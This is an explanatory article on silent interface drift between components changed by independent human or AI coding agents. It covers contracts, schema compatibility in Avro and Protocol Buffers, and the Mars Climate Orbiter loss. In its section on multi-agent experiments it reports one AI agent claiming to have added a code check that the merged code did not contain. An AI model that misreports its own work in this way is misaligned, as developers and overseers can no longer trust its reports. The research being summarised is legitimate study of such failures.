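# Keeping interfaces consistent when many independent agents modify separate components

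## Components, interfaces and the agents that change them

Interface consistency is the software engineering problem of keeping the parts of a system working together while different people or AI systems change them at the same time. Almost all sizable software consists of components, which are parts that somebody can change separately. A component may be as small as a function (a few lines of code that do one job, such as adding tax to a price) or as large as a service (a program that runs on its own computers and answers requests from other programs).

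A component's interface is everything about it that other components can rely on: the names they use to call it, the values they pass to it (arguments), the structure of the data it returns, and how it behaves. In a large system, a component and the components that use it often have different owners.

### Orders and Billing

Take an online shop with a component named Orders, which stores what customers have bought. When another component asks for order number 17, Orders returns this record:

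`{"id": 17, "total": 40, "currency": "EUR"}`

The record has three fields, each with a name and a value. A second component, Billing, requests the record, reads `id` and `total`, and produces an invoice for 40. It does not use `currency`, because the shop has so far sold only in euros. Orders is the provider, the component that offers the interface, and Billing is the consumer, the component that uses it. A different agent maintains each component. An agent is any human programmer or AI system that changes a component on its own judgement.

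Programmers often call a provider's interface an API, short for application programming interface, especially when consumers reach it over a network. Many APIs come with a schema, a formal description of the fields and types in a record. The schema for Orders might specify that `id` is a whole number, `total` is a number and `currency` is three letters of text. A program can compare any record with the schema and reject one in which `total` holds the word "forty". But the interface also includes rules that the schema leaves out. Every invoice depends on a `total` of 40 meaning forty euros rather than forty cents, and this schema doesn't specify which it means.

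Agents check their work with tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the one the test's author wanted. The Billing agent might write a test that runs its code on the record for order 17 and checks that the invoice comes to 40. A pass is good evidence that the code handles order 17 correctly, but weaker evidence that it handles orders the author never thought of.

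The code sits in a version control system, usually Git, which stores every saved state of the files as a commit. To change the code, an agent copies the latest commit and edits the copy. The difference between the copy and the original, written as lines to remove and lines to add, is a patch.

Suppose both agents start on Monday from the same commit. The Orders agent adds a field for discounts, and the Billing agent changes the layout of the invoice. By Friday there are two patches, which somebody has to merge into one new state of the code. The version control system compares the lines each patch changes. Where both patches change the same or adjacent lines, it reports a conflict, and an agent has to resolve it. Where they change different lines, it applies both automatically, which is called a clean merge.

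Merging software compares lines of text and does not run the program. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) points out that a clean merge therefore does not guarantee correct behaviour. Two patches that each work alone can merge cleanly into a system that fails. If no check reports the mismatch between provider and consumer, the result is silent interface drift.

### Why the work is divided

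For a shop this small, one agent could write both components and the problem would hardly arise. Larger systems take too long for one agent to build and contain too much for one agent to keep in mind. The work therefore has to be split among several agents, and where it is divided matters a good deal.

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two ways of dividing a small indexing program into modules. "Module" is Parnas's word for a component, defined as a "responsibility assignment". In the first design, each module carried out one processing step, and the modules shared tables in memory. In the second, each module hid one design decision from the others, such as how to store the lines of text. Changing the storage format meant changing every module in the first design but only one in the second.

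The same principle helps the Orders agent, which can move the shop's records to another database without any change to Billing, because nothing in the three-field record depends on the database. Parnas expected that groups working on well-chosen modules would have "little need for communication". But it is hard to choose modules well. Parnas's own second design fixed the order in which one module listed its results, although programs could have done without that guarantee. Parnas classed this as a design error because it ruled out other good ways of building the module. A consumer may start to use anything a provider exposes, and after that it is awkward to change.

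Hiding a component's decisions does not settle what the component and its consumers must do for each other. *Applying “Design by Contract”* (Meyer, 1992) defines these obligations through preconditions, which the consumer must satisfy before making a request, and postconditions, which the provider must satisfy when it returns a result. In Meyer's example, a customer in Paris gives a courier a package of no more than 5 kilograms and pays 100 francs, and the courier must deliver it within four hours. The courier has no duty to deal with a package that is too heavy or unpaid.

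The conditions also determine who is at fault for a failure, since a broken precondition is a bug in the consumer and a broken postcondition is a bug in the provider. For Orders, the precondition might be that order 17 exists. The postcondition might be that the record has the same `id` as the request and a `total` in whole euros, which would fill the gap that the schema left. A contract is a written statement of such conditions that a program or a person can check. It can state what a provider promises or what a consumer needs.

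Parnas and Meyer were mostly concerned with how to arrange code. In 1968, Melvin Conway had written about the people who produce it, arguing that organisations produce designs that are "copies of the communication structures of these organizations" (quoted in Colyer, 2020, *How Do Committees Invent? and Ironies of Automation*). Choosing who works with whom therefore already rules out some designs, because the people who would have to talk to each other to build them have no channel for it. Conway granted that coordination seems to lower each small group's output, but thought it "provides the only possibility" of getting a unified system from them.

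This is in some tension with Parnas's hope that the groups would hardly need to talk, but the two views are compatible if most of the talking happens early. Parnas's modularizations include the decisions that the groups have to make before independent work can start, and these include the names and types that cross the boundary. Once the groups have agreed on `id`, `total` and `currency`, they can work separately until somebody needs to change something they agreed on.

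### What an AI coding agent does

An AI coding agent is a language model (a program that produces text in response to text) connected to tools that let it act on a codebase (all the code for a system). *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) distinguishes these agents from two earlier kinds of help: autocompletion, which suggests the next bit of code as a programmer types, and chat assistants, which answer a single question. An agent works through a task largely by itself in the live code, and may start other agents to do parts of it.

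The model alone can only produce text. The software that runs it, the harness, does everything else:

1. The harness sends the model the task, along with a list of the actions available.
2. The model replies with an action, for instance a request to open the file that lays out Billing's invoices.
3. The harness carries out the action and returns the result, here the contents of the file.
4. The model asks for an edit, then for a run of the tests, and gets back the list of failures.
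5. The cycle repeats until the model declares the task finished, and the edits it has made become a patch.

The cycle can repeat many times in a session. Baumann and colleagues, whose work *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* summarises, counted more than 355,000 tool calls in 6,000 sessions, or about 59 per session. A simple harness can support this. Mini-swe-agent, one of two harnesses that Xia and colleagues used for their experiments on real code, does little more than pass tool calls back and forth.

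A model can take the current state of the code into account only as far as its harness has fetched it. Suppose the Orders agent renames `total` to `amount` on Tuesday. A Billing agent that copied the code on Monday still has `total` in its files, and all its tests can still pass. Programmers who share an office might mention the change to each other, but AI agents have no such channel unless somebody builds one or the person in charge of both passes the news along.

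### One plan or separate principals

That last possibility depends on someone being in charge of both. A principal is the person or organisation whose request an agent carries out, and two agents may or may not share one.

In the simpler case, one person directs all the agents. A shop's owner who wants discounts on invoices might give half the job to an agent working on Orders and half to an agent working on Billing. The owner knows both tasks, can give both agents the same name for the new field, and can have either agent redo its half. Developers who run several AI sessions at once are in this position. *ParallelPilot* (2026) draws on interviews with 14 such developers, all from one research organisation. Ten had run parallel sessions more than 30 times, and the other four had done so between 10 and 30 times.

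Agents can share a plan without always being up to date with each other. Xia and colleagues list several arrangements in use, in which agents work on shared state, take direction from an explicit orchestrator, send one another updates as they go, or work in isolation until somebody merges the results. They note that isolation can also be a temporary gap in an otherwise well-coordinated system. The plan may also lack detail. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* reports that Tang and colleagues analysed 11,579 sessions and found that developers rarely specify a task fully at the start and instead refine it during the session. An instruction to one agent may therefore contradict an earlier instruction to another without anyone noticing.

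Now suppose Billing belongs to an accounting firm with two hundred shops as customers. The shop asks its agent to tidy up Orders. The same week, the firm asks its own agent to add payment reminders to Billing. Neither knows about the other's request, and the shop may not know which fields the firm's software reads. The two keep their code in separate version control systems, so no merge would reveal a conflict, and the new versions first interact when they are already running.

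Nobody has authority over both agents. The shop benefits from a neater record while the firm has to make the repairs, so even with full information the two might disagree about whether to make the change. Each may also have good reasons to keep its code private.

Many cases fall between one plan and separate principals. Two departments of one company share a superior and perhaps a codebase, but not a task list, and the superior may be several levels up and not know what `total` is. The distinction still affects how widely an experimental result applies. When researchers choose both tasks, start both agents from the same commit and merge the patches themselves, they learn what agents do when information is missing. They learn less about what happens when the two sides want different things, or when one side does not know that the other exists.

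The number of people who already work with several agents is only roughly known. *Agents on a leash* (2026), from the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reports on a late April 2026 survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals. It found that 69% used a single agent, 16% used multiple overlapping or coordinated agents, and 17% used multiple specialised ones. The question was not limited to coding, and several agents may run in turn instead of at once, so these figures are a loose guide to parallel coding.

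They also leave out parallel work by colleagues who each run one agent. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers by a company that sells programming tools, found that 68% used coding agents at work every day in May–July 2026. At that rate, about seven people on a team of ten would use agents on a typical day, each giving instructions that the others may never read.

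## What silent interface drift is and how it arises

Suppose the Orders agent decides to handle money in whole cents, which avoids rounding errors. Orders now returns this record for order 17:

`{"id": 17, "total": 4000, "currency": "EUR"}`

Billing still reads `total`, but it invoices the customer for 4,000 euros instead of 40, and the customer will probably be the first to notice. The schema accepts the record because 4000 is a number. The Orders tests pass because the agent has updated them to expect 4000, and the Billing tests pass because they run on a saved copy of the old record.

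This is silent interface drift, in which a provider and a consumer come to rely on different assumptions about an interface and no check that anybody ran detects the mismatch. Whether drift is silent therefore depends on the checks as well as the code. One test that ran the new Orders with Billing and checked the invoice would have exposed this mismatch before release.

### How drift differs from other failures

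A textual merge conflict arises when edits overlap on the same lines, and it may have nothing to do with an interface, for instance when two agents reword the same comment. Drift can come from edits in different files or, as with the shop and the accounting firm, in different version control systems.

A build error occurs while a compiler is translating source code into a program that can run. If Billing calls a function that Orders no longer has, the compiler will, in many languages, stop and name the missing function. The provider and consumer disagree about the interface, but someone finds out immediately.

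An ordinary bug is in one component. If Billing applies the wrong tax rate, its agent can find the mistake without looking at Orders. In the cents example, each component does what its own agent intended, and nobody can say which line is wrong until somebody decides what `total` should mean. If a contract already defines `total`, a violation of the contract is a bug, and it is also drift if no check catches it.

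The switch to cents is also a breaking change, meaning a change to a provider that makes at least one existing consumer fail or give wrong results. If the Orders agent had announced it a month ahead and the Billing agent had adapted, there would have been no drift, because both agents would have interpreted `total` the same way on the day of the switch. Such announcements are often missing. *Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that other programs use. In that study, Mostafa and colleagues found documentation for only 27.7% of the incompatible behaviour changes they detected.

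In *Proactive Detection of Collaboration Conflicts*, Brun, Holmes and colleagues (2011) examined past merges in three open-source projects and found 399 conflicts. Of these, 266 were textual. In the other 133, the patches merged cleanly but the combined code failed to build or failed its tests. The projects are old and the programmers were human, so the proportions may not hold today. The count also excludes silent drift, because a mismatch that the tests missed was recorded as a successful merge.

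### What can drift

The table lists seven things about an interface that can drift, roughly from the easiest to notice to the hardest.

| What drifts | Example of a change to Orders | Effect on Billing |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `total` becomes `amount` | Billing usually stops with an error when it looks for `total` |
| Arguments | Every request must now include a shop number | Orders rejects Billing's requests |
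| Type | `total` becomes the text "40" | An error in some languages, a wrong sum in others |
| Data shape | Orders returns a list containing the record | Billing finds no `total` where it looks for one |
| Meaning or unit | `total` is in cents | An invoice for 4,000 euros |
| Invariant | After a discount, `total` no longer equals the sum of the item prices | Invoices that do not add up |
| Timing | Orders replies before it has applied the discount | Some invoices show the full price |

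A wrong name tends to cause an error as soon as the line runs. In one example that Xia and colleagues constructed, a patch renames `phone2numeric`, a function in the web framework Django that turns the letters in a phone number into digits. Meanwhile, another agent writes a new function that calls it by the old name. The patches merge cleanly, but the combined code stops with an error message that includes the new name.

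Other languages check less; JavaScript, for example, does not check how many arguments a call passes. Chen and colleagues describe a chat-bot plugin for coffee-shop polls that used `_.sample()` from the JavaScript library lodash. In version 3.10.1, calling this function with a count of 3 returned a list of three random items. In version 4.17.21, it ignores the count and returns a single item. The call still ran, and the plugin ended up with an empty list of coffee shops. The only sign of the problem was six failed tests, whose error messages named only the test file, not lodash.

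In *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), the same research team (Chen, Bi and colleagues) reviewed 97 studies of such changes. They call a change syntactic if it alters the visible form of an interface, such as a name or a type, and behavioural if it alters only the behaviour. In one of the studies, of JavaScript packages, 1,034 of 1,519 breaking changes (68%) were behavioural and only 111 were renames. Researchers have nevertheless paid more attention to syntactic changes, because a program can list those by comparing two versions of the code.

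Changes that are harder to notice may also do more damage. According to the review, Mostafa and colleagues found 296 behavioural incompatibilities in Java libraries. The 36% that only an elaborate test would reveal caused 54% of the 112 real-world bugs in the study.

Units are hard to check because the data do not show them: 4000 is a perfectly good number of euros. With an invariant, a rule that has to stay true whatever the program does, there may not even be a wrong value in the data that pass between components. Xia and colleagues illustrate this with a small price service. One agent adds a cache, a store of recent answers that saves a trip to the database. Its patch also changes the existing function for updating a price, so that each update deletes the cached copy. Another agent, starting from the same original code, adds `bulk_update`, which writes many new prices straight to the database.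 Each patch is correct alone, and they merge cleanly. Now suppose that item x costs 100 and the shop lowers it to 80:

1. `get_price("x")` finds nothing in the cache, reads 100 from the database and keeps a copy in the cache.
2. `bulk_update` writes 80 to the database.
3. `get_price("x")` finds 100 in the cache and returns it.

One patch introduced a rule that any code that changes a price must also clear the cached copy. The other patch started from a copy of the code made before that rule existed, so it breaks the rule even though every name, argument, type and unit still matches.

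Tests can easily miss this failure. A test that runs the bulk update and then reads the price will pass even on the merged code, because the cache is still empty when the price is read. To catch the failure, a test has to read the price both before and after the update, and an agent that doesn't know about the cache has little reason to write such a test.

*Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (2023) has an example based on a real merge in Jsoup, a Java library for reading web pages. The code called twice a function that removes surplus spaces, although once was enough. Two developers noticed this, and each deleted a different call. The merged code no longer calls the function, so the surplus spaces remain. A test for surplus spaces passes with either change alone but fails with both, a pattern known as interference. *RefFilter* (2025) applies the same idea to values inside the running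 program instead of test results. In this example, the resulting text is identical in the original and both developers' versions, and differs only after the merge.

Drift can also depend on timing, so the same code can work on one run and fail on the next. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes two AI agents that each deleted and recreated the same temporary location, `/tmp/t1`, for their test data. The second agent did this just after the first, and the first continued with the wrong data without detecting the change. The error would not have happened if one agent had finished before the other started.

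### How the assumptions come apart

Drift has several causes, and only some of them would go away if every agent were competent and careful.

Careful reading does not correct an outdated view of another component. The agent that wrote `bulk_update` could have read every line of its copy of the code without finding a cache. Compiled programs can be out of date in the same way. The Java compiler copies certain fixed values from a library into the programs that use it. If the library raises its maximum number of retries from 3 to 5, a program that isn't recompiled will keep using the limit of 3, with no error. One of the studies in Chen and colleagues' review found 252 stale values of this kind in a collection of Java programs.

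The tests can also contain the outdated view. Running the real Orders would be slow and require a database, so Billing's tests probably replace it with a mock or stub that gives a fixed reply, in this case a record with a `total` of 40. After the switch to cents, the stub still returns 40, so Billing's tests keep passing no matter how many the agent adds. The agent can update the stub, but only after it learns that Orders has changed.

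*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* describes a related case in which the coding tool Kimi Code rebuilt a Python library, with some agents writing the code and others the tests. The agents had no complete shared contract, and the first combined run produced nine failures. These failures were visible because the tests ran against the real code. If the tests had run against a stub built on the same guesses as the tests, they might well have passed.

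Agents with up-to-date information can still disagree. If the specification leaves a choice open, two agents working at the same time may settle it differently. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of AI agents separate requests whose results had to work together. In a simplified example, one agent writes a lookup function that returns a list, and the other writes code that expects a dictionary (a set of labelled values). In 53% of the failures the researchers examined on tasks of this type, the agents' code merged cleanly but had a mismatched name, signature (what a function takes and returns) or data shape.

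A careful agent might notice the open choice and ask about it, but only if it knows there is somebody to ask and recognises that the choice matters to the other side. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) let pairs of agents exchange messages while they worked. One pair agreed on exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use, and the result failed. Better agents would ask better questions, but a specification that settled every choice in advance would be nearly as detailed as the code itself.

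Sometimes the agents agree, but one of them does not keep its promise. In another of these runs, an agent promised to add a check at the start of a function and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code did not contain the check. The other agent had relied on the promise and could not see its partner's files. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 32% to broken commitments. They attributed another 42% to agents that were clearly told about their partner's work but wrote code as if that work did not exist.

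More competent agents would probably avoid most of these failures. Mediratta and colleagues saw runs in which both agents agreed on a correct design and tried to follow it, but the work still failed, sometimes because each agent left the merging to the other.

### The loss of Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because software did not use the agreed units. The spacecraft launched on 11 December 1998. Lockheed Martin Astronautics, in Denver, operated it, and a team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) navigated it. One interface between the two teams was a file. The spacecraft often fired small thrusters to slow the spinning wheels that controlled its orientation, and each firing pushed it slightly off course. A program on the ground wrote the size of each push into the file, and the navigation software used this data to calculate the spacecraft's path.

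A written specification required these figures in newton-seconds, the metric unit, but according to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the program wrote them in pound-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of every firing by that factor.

The file also had formatting errors, which people noticed straight away and which made it unusable for the first four months of the flight. During that time, the navigators relied on e-mails telling them when the thrusters fired. Once the format was fixed in April 1999, they started using the file, but its figures were still in the wrong unit. Within a week they could tell that the figures understated the effect of the thrusters, but they did not find out why.

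Most of the push was at right angles to the line between the spacecraft and Earth, so the navigators could not measure it directly. The spacecraft was calculating the same quantity in the correct unit and sending the results to Earth, but the navigation team did not know this until long after launch. The team also tried to resolve the discrepancies by e-mail instead of using the project's formal procedure for reporting problems. Apparently nobody had tested the ground software from end to end.

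The orbiter reached Mars on 23 September 1999. It should have passed 226 kilometres above the surface at its closest point. Later estimates put the actual altitude at 57 kilometres, and engineers thought the orbiter could survive no lower than 80. Six days after the loss, they found the factor of 4.45 error.

This drift was silent even though the navigators had seen that something was wrong, because they had seen only a symptom. No check had revealed that the two sides were using different units, although comparing the file with its specification would have done so. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, the laboratory's director, Edward Stone, also emphasized the "inability to recognize and correct this simple error".

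Under Meyer's rule, the fault lies with the provider, and the investigators also identified the unit used in the ground software as the root cause. They listed eight contributing causes as well, including poor communication between the teams and too little training. NASA found that the software's developers needed more training in the importance of following the specification.

### Relying on behaviour that nobody promised

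A provider can also break a consumer while keeping every promise in its contract. Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer, observed that once an interface has enough users, those promises stop mattering, because "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody". Programmers call this Hyrum's law. *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law*, an essay by an engineer who had to deal with its consequences, discusses it.

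Interfaces can also drift silently when developers work in parallel. In an example from *DeltaImpactFinder* (2015), a logging library has one function that records a single message and another that records a batch by calling the first function for each message. One developer adds a filter to the single-message function, which at first also filters batches. Meanwhile, another developer rewrites the batch function to store its messages directly. The changes merge without conflict, but the filter no longer applies to batches because it relied on a call between the two functions that was never a guaranteed part of the library's interface.

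Developers can mark parts of a library as internal, but some consumers use them anyway. Chen and colleagues' review reports that about 4.8% of the consumers in one study of Java packages did so, and that updates broke 20.6% of these consumers, compared with 11.6% overall. Even careful maintainers can break other people's code, because they often cannot tell which parts of their own code others use. The review gives this as a likely reason why popular functions break about as often as unpopular ones.

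The order of results is a hard case for the definition of drift. Suppose Orders returns a list of a customer's purchases. The documentation doesn't specify their order, but the database happens to return the newest first, and Billing takes the first entry whenever it needs the latest purchase. When the Orders agent moves the records to another database that returns the oldest first, Billing starts sending reminders about purchases that customers paid for years ago.

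This is drift, because Billing depends on a sequence that the Orders agent considers free to change, and no check reports the difference. The drift began long before the move, when the Billing agent wrote the line that takes the first entry. Drift can last for years without causing a failure, and the change that exposes it may be one that the contract allows.

Under Meyer's rule, Billing is at fault, since Orders never guaranteed a sequence. That seems right, but the rule does little to prevent the next case. The essay describes the same problem with `HashMap`, a standard Java structure for looking up values. Its documentation states that it guarantees no order. In practice, the order stays the same for years until a new version of Java changes it. A large company may then find thousands of places in its code that relied on the old order, mostly by accident.

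The company can ask the owners of all that code to fix it, but by the next upgrade more code will need fixing. The provider can instead guarantee the accidental behavior. When Java 7 changed the order in which tests ran, the developers of JUnit, a Java testing tool, did this by specifying an order that matched the old one. The essay's author and colleagues instead altered their copy of Java so that the order varied from run to run. They had to report the code that broke only once, because nobody could come to depend on the order again.

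So the consumer can be at fault even though the provider is better placed to prevent the failure, because one change to the provider protects consumers its agent doesn't know about. But random variation works only for behaviour that consumers can do without. Billing, for example, needs to know the unit of `total`, so the Orders agent has to choose one, document it, and find a way to change it later without breaking the code that relies on it.

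## Schema evolution and the rules of compatibility

Schema evolution means changing a schema while other programs are still using it, for example by adding a field, renaming one or changing a unit. The agents who maintain Orders and Billing seldom switch to a new schema at the same time, so for a while new code has to read old records and old code has to read new ones. Some old records may stay in storage for years after the last program that wrote them is gone. By comparing the two schemas, an agent can predict many of the cases where code written for one will fail to read records written with the other.

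### Backward and forward compatibility

Every message has a writer and a reader. When Billing asks for order 17, Orders writes the record and Billing reads it. For any schema s, let W(s) be the set of messages that a program using s can write, and R(s) the set of messages that a program using s can read without error. A ⊆ B means that everything in set A is also in set B.

- **Backward compatibility** is W(old) ⊆ R(new). Code on the new schema can read everything written under the old one.
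- **Forward compatibility** is W(new) ⊆ R(old). Code on the old schema can read everything written under the new one.

These definitions determine which side has to upgrade first. If Billing, the reader, upgrades first, it must read messages from the old Orders, which works if W(old) ⊆ R(new). By the time Orders upgrades, no old reader is left to receive its new messages. So if a change is only backward compatible, the readers must upgrade first. If Orders upgrades first, the old Billing receives its new messages, which works only if W(new) ⊆ R(old). So if a change is only forward compatible, the writers must upgrade first.

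This reasoning assumes that messages disappear once they are read, but many systems keep them. Apache Kafka, a widely used system for passing messages between services, stores them in a log called a topic, and a consumer can reread the topic from the beginning. Old messages are still there after everyone has upgraded, and if a change is only forward compatible, the new readers may be unable to read them. Confluent, which sells a platform built on Kafka, therefore adds a step for such changes. After the writers upgrade, someone has to make sure that consumers can no longer reach the old data before the readers upgrade.

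A change that meets both conditions is fully compatible, so the two sides can upgrade in any order. This is especially useful when nobody can set the order, for example when the accounting firm owns Billing and the shop cannot tell the firm when to upgrade.

### How Avro matches fields

Whether a reader can handle an unfamiliar message depends on the format. Avro, which is common in Kafka systems, keeps records small by leaving out the field names. If the schema has one integer field, `id`, the record for order 17 is one byte, `22` in hexadecimal. Adding a second field, `region`, set to "EU", makes the record four bytes, `22 04 45 55`, where `04` encodes the length of the text and `45` and `55` are its two letters.

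Avro's binary encoding doesn't include field names or mark where one field ends and the next begins, so a reader needs the writer's schema as well as its own. According to the Apache Avro specification, any system that stores Avro data should keep the writer's schema with it. Including the whole schema in a single message would take up too much space, so the message can include an eight-byte fingerprint that identifies the schema instead.

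The reader decodes the bytes with the writer's schema and then fits the result to its own:

1. It matches fields by name, so their order doesn't matter.
2. If the record has a field that the reader's schema lacks, the reader ignores it.
3. If the record lacks a field that the reader's schema has, the reader fills in the default value from its own schema.
4. If its schema gives no default for that field, the reader reports an error.

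The effect of most changes follows from these steps.

| Change to an Avro schema | Backward compatible | Forward compatible | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a field with a default | Yes | Yes | New readers use the default on old records, and old readers ignore the field |
| Add a field without a default | No | Yes | New readers have no value to use on old records |
| Remove a field that had a default | Yes | Yes | New readers ignore the field, and old readers use the default |
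| Remove a field that had no default | Yes | No | Old readers have no value to use on new records |
| Widen a number type, such as `int` to `long` | Yes | No | Avro converts numbers to a larger type but not to a smaller one |

Renaming `total` to `amount` counts as removing one field and adding another, so without defaults it fails in both directions. In Avro implementations that support aliases, the new schema can list `total` as an alias of `amount`, which lets new readers accept old records. Old versions of Billing still fail on new records, though at least they fail with an error.

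### Two compatible steps that make an incompatible change

Suppose the Orders schema goes through three versions. Version 1 has only `id`. Version 2 adds `region` with the default "EU". Version 3 keeps `region` but drops the default, perhaps because an agent noticed that every program now fills in the field and assumed the default was unnecessary.

The agent would be right about the programs. Avro applies defaults only when reading. A writer on version 2 always encodes `region`, even when its value equals the default, so a reader on version 3 finds the field in every version 2 record. The version 1 records are the problem.

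| Reader's schema | Version 1 record, `22` | Version 2 record, `22 04 45 55` |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2 | `id` 17, `region` "EU" from the default | `id` 17, `region` "EU" from the record |
| Version 3 | Error, because `region` has no value | `id` 17, `region` "EU" from the record |

Each step is backward compatible, since W(1) ⊆ R(2) and W(2) ⊆ R(3), but W(1) is not contained in R(3). The two inclusions don't guarantee W(1) ⊆ R(3) because R(2) is larger than W(2). Readers on version 2 accept records without a region, although writers on version 2 never produce them. W(1) would be contained in R(3) if R(2) ⊆ R(3), that is, if each new reader accepted everything the previous reader did.

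Transitive compatibility closes this gap by requiring the new schema to be compatible with every earlier version, not only the latest. An agent could check this by hand, but many organisations leave it to a schema registry, a service that stores the versions of each schema. Before Orders can use version 3, its agent submits the schema to the registry, which compares it with one or more stored versions under the organisation's chosen rule. The registry stores the schema and gives it an identifier if it passes, and rejects it otherwise. TIBCO's *Compatibility Types*, a manual page for another registry, describes the same procedure, in which an incompatible schema produces an error.

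A registry can do this before anyone writes a message and without a list of the consumers, but the result depends on the compatibility rule. Confluent's registry would accept version 3, because by default it checks backward compatibility only with the latest version. This default is a little odd, because Confluent says it prefers backward compatibility so that consumers can rewind to the beginning of a topic. If the topic still holds version 1 records, a consumer on version 3 that rewinds will fail on them. Confluent's transitive setting would reject version 3 and seems the better choice for anyone who keeps old messages.

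Sometimes an agent needs to make an incompatible change, such as changing a field from a number to text. The registry's owner can turn off the compatibility check and upgrade every program at the same time. More often, according to Confluent, teams start a new topic for the new schema and move the programs over to it.

Incompatible changes seem to be common even in heavily used software. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Interface-Variant Dynamics in Software Ecosystems*, examined the history of message schemas in gRPC, Apache Thrift and Kafka, three systems that other services use to communicate. Their rule classed 160 of 334 changes as breaking, but when they tested it on other projects' schemas, only about two-thirds of the changes it rejected were incompatible according to established checkers.

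### Field numbers in Protocol Buffers

Protocol Buffers, a message format from Google, identifies fields by number. In its notation, the schema for Orders might contain these lines:

`int32 id = 1;`
`int32 total = 2;`
`string currency = 3;`

The numbers after the equals signs are permanent labels. A message in the format's usual binary form carries the label 2 and the value 40, but not the word `total`, so an agent can rename `total` to `amount` without affecting any message. But changing the field's number from 2 to 4 amounts to deleting the field and adding another.

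A reader that finds a field number it doesn't recognise keeps the value as an unknown field and includes that field if it later passes the message on. A new `discount` field can therefore pass through a component that still uses the old schema. The field is lost if that component converts the message to JSON (the text format of the record for order 17) or builds a new message by copying the fields one at a time.

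When a field is missing in Protocol Buffers, the reader gets the default for its type, such as zero for numbers or empty text for strings, so the *Language Guide (proto 3)* lists removing a field as a safe change. But if Orders stopped sending `total`, Billing would read zero and could send the customer an invoice for zero. Avro would stop with an error. An agent can mark `total` as optional so that Billing's code can distinguish a missing total from a total of zero, but someone has to write that check.

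A deleted field's number must never be reused. Suppose the Orders agent deletes `currency` and, a year later, another agent gives its number, 3, to a new field for the customer's e-mail address. A copy of Billing on the old schema will read the address as a currency and may print it on an invoice. The format provides no way to detect this. The guide describes an error as the "best case scenario" and lists leaked personal data and corrupted data as other possible results.

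To prevent this, the agent who deletes the field adds the line `reserved 3;` to the schema. The compiler that turns the schema into code will then reject any reuse of the number. This protects against mistakes by agents who may start work years later and never read the file's history, but only if the first agent remembers to add the line. *Semantic Completeness for Correct Maintenance* (2026) audits a history of schemas with 4,020 numbered slots and finds 50 deletions. In one message type from Temporal, a system for running long-lived programs, the number 7 has been used for both the address of an archive and a set of search aliases.

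### Extending the rule to calls

So far the consumer has been the reader, but in a call each side both reads and writes. Billing writes a request, which Orders reads, and Orders then writes a response, which Billing reads. If the agent upgrades Orders but not Billing, the requests have to be backward compatible and the responses forward compatible.

A provider can satisfy both conditions without looking at any consumer's code. It must accept every request that the old provider accepted, and answer each one only with responses that the old provider could have given to that request. A response that the old provider could have given only to a different request breaks this rule, as when the new Orders answers a request for order 17 with the record for order 18.

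An edit that is harmless in a request schema can break consumers in a response schema. Suppose a new schema allows `currency` to be blank. Consumers can still fill it in when they send requests, but they may receive responses with a blank that their code doesn't handle. *Type Safety with JSON Subschema* (2019) describes a program that tests whether every document that fits one schema also fits another. To check an upgrade, an agent would use it to confirm that every document that fits the old request schema fits the new one, and that every document that fits the new response schema fits the old one.

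Programming language researchers had already worked out the general form of this rule. Liskov and Wing (1994), in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping*, asked when objects of one type can safely take the place of objects of another. Their answer was that anything provable about the original type must also hold for the replacement. If the old Orders is the original and the new Orders the replacement, their conditions become a checklist for an upgrade:

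- The new provider accepts arguments of at least the same types.
- It returns a result of the same type or a narrower one.
- It reports no kinds of error that the old one did not.
- Its precondition is no stricter: whenever the old precondition holds, so does the new one.
- Its postcondition is no weaker: whenever the new postcondition holds, so does the old one.

Meyer's courier had to deliver packages of up to 5 kilograms within four hours. The courier could raise the weight limit to 10 kilograms or shorten the delivery time to three hours, but existing customers would have cause to complain if the limit fell to 4 kilograms or the time rose to five hours.

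A compiler can check the first three conditions, but Liskov and Wing show that these are too weak on their own. A stack returns the item added last, and a queue returns the item added first. Both can have `put` and `get` operations with identical types, so the types alone would allow either to replace the other. But a program written for a stack will probably go wrong if it gets a queue.

They also show that checking each call separately can miss a problem when several programs share an object. In their example, a window on a screen can move only up and to the right, so a program can rely on never finding it lower than before. A new version allows moves in any direction. All the old calls still work, but another program can now move the window down, which makes the first program's assumption false. Billing would have a similar problem if Orders had never allowed a `total` to be lowered and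 then began to allow it. One of their solutions is to write such constraints into the specification, so that every replacement must preserve them.

Some consumers need more than this, because they depend on something eventually happening. The review *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* reports on a study of 3,075 web APIs in which the most frequent breaking change was changing the type of a response field, with 23,048 cases in 714 APIs. The second most frequent was removing a value from the fixed list that a response field could take, with 21,210 cases in 319 APIs. Removing a value can break a consumer even though it satisfies the rule for calls, since the provider returns nothing new. For example, if Billing sends a receipt when an order's status becomes `PAID`, and Orders stops using `PAID`, Billing never sends the receipt. Liskov and Wing deliberately left guarantees that something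 will eventually happen out of their definition, which covers only guarantees that nothing bad happens.

### New fields and new values

Taken strictly, the rule for calls forbids even adding a `discount` field to the response, because the old Orders could never have returned one. In practice, providers add fields all the time. They can do so because the rule is stricter than forward compatibility, which only requires that Billing can read the new responses, even if the old Orders could not have written them. R(old) can be much larger than W(old), and how much larger depends on what Billing does with a field it doesn't recognise.

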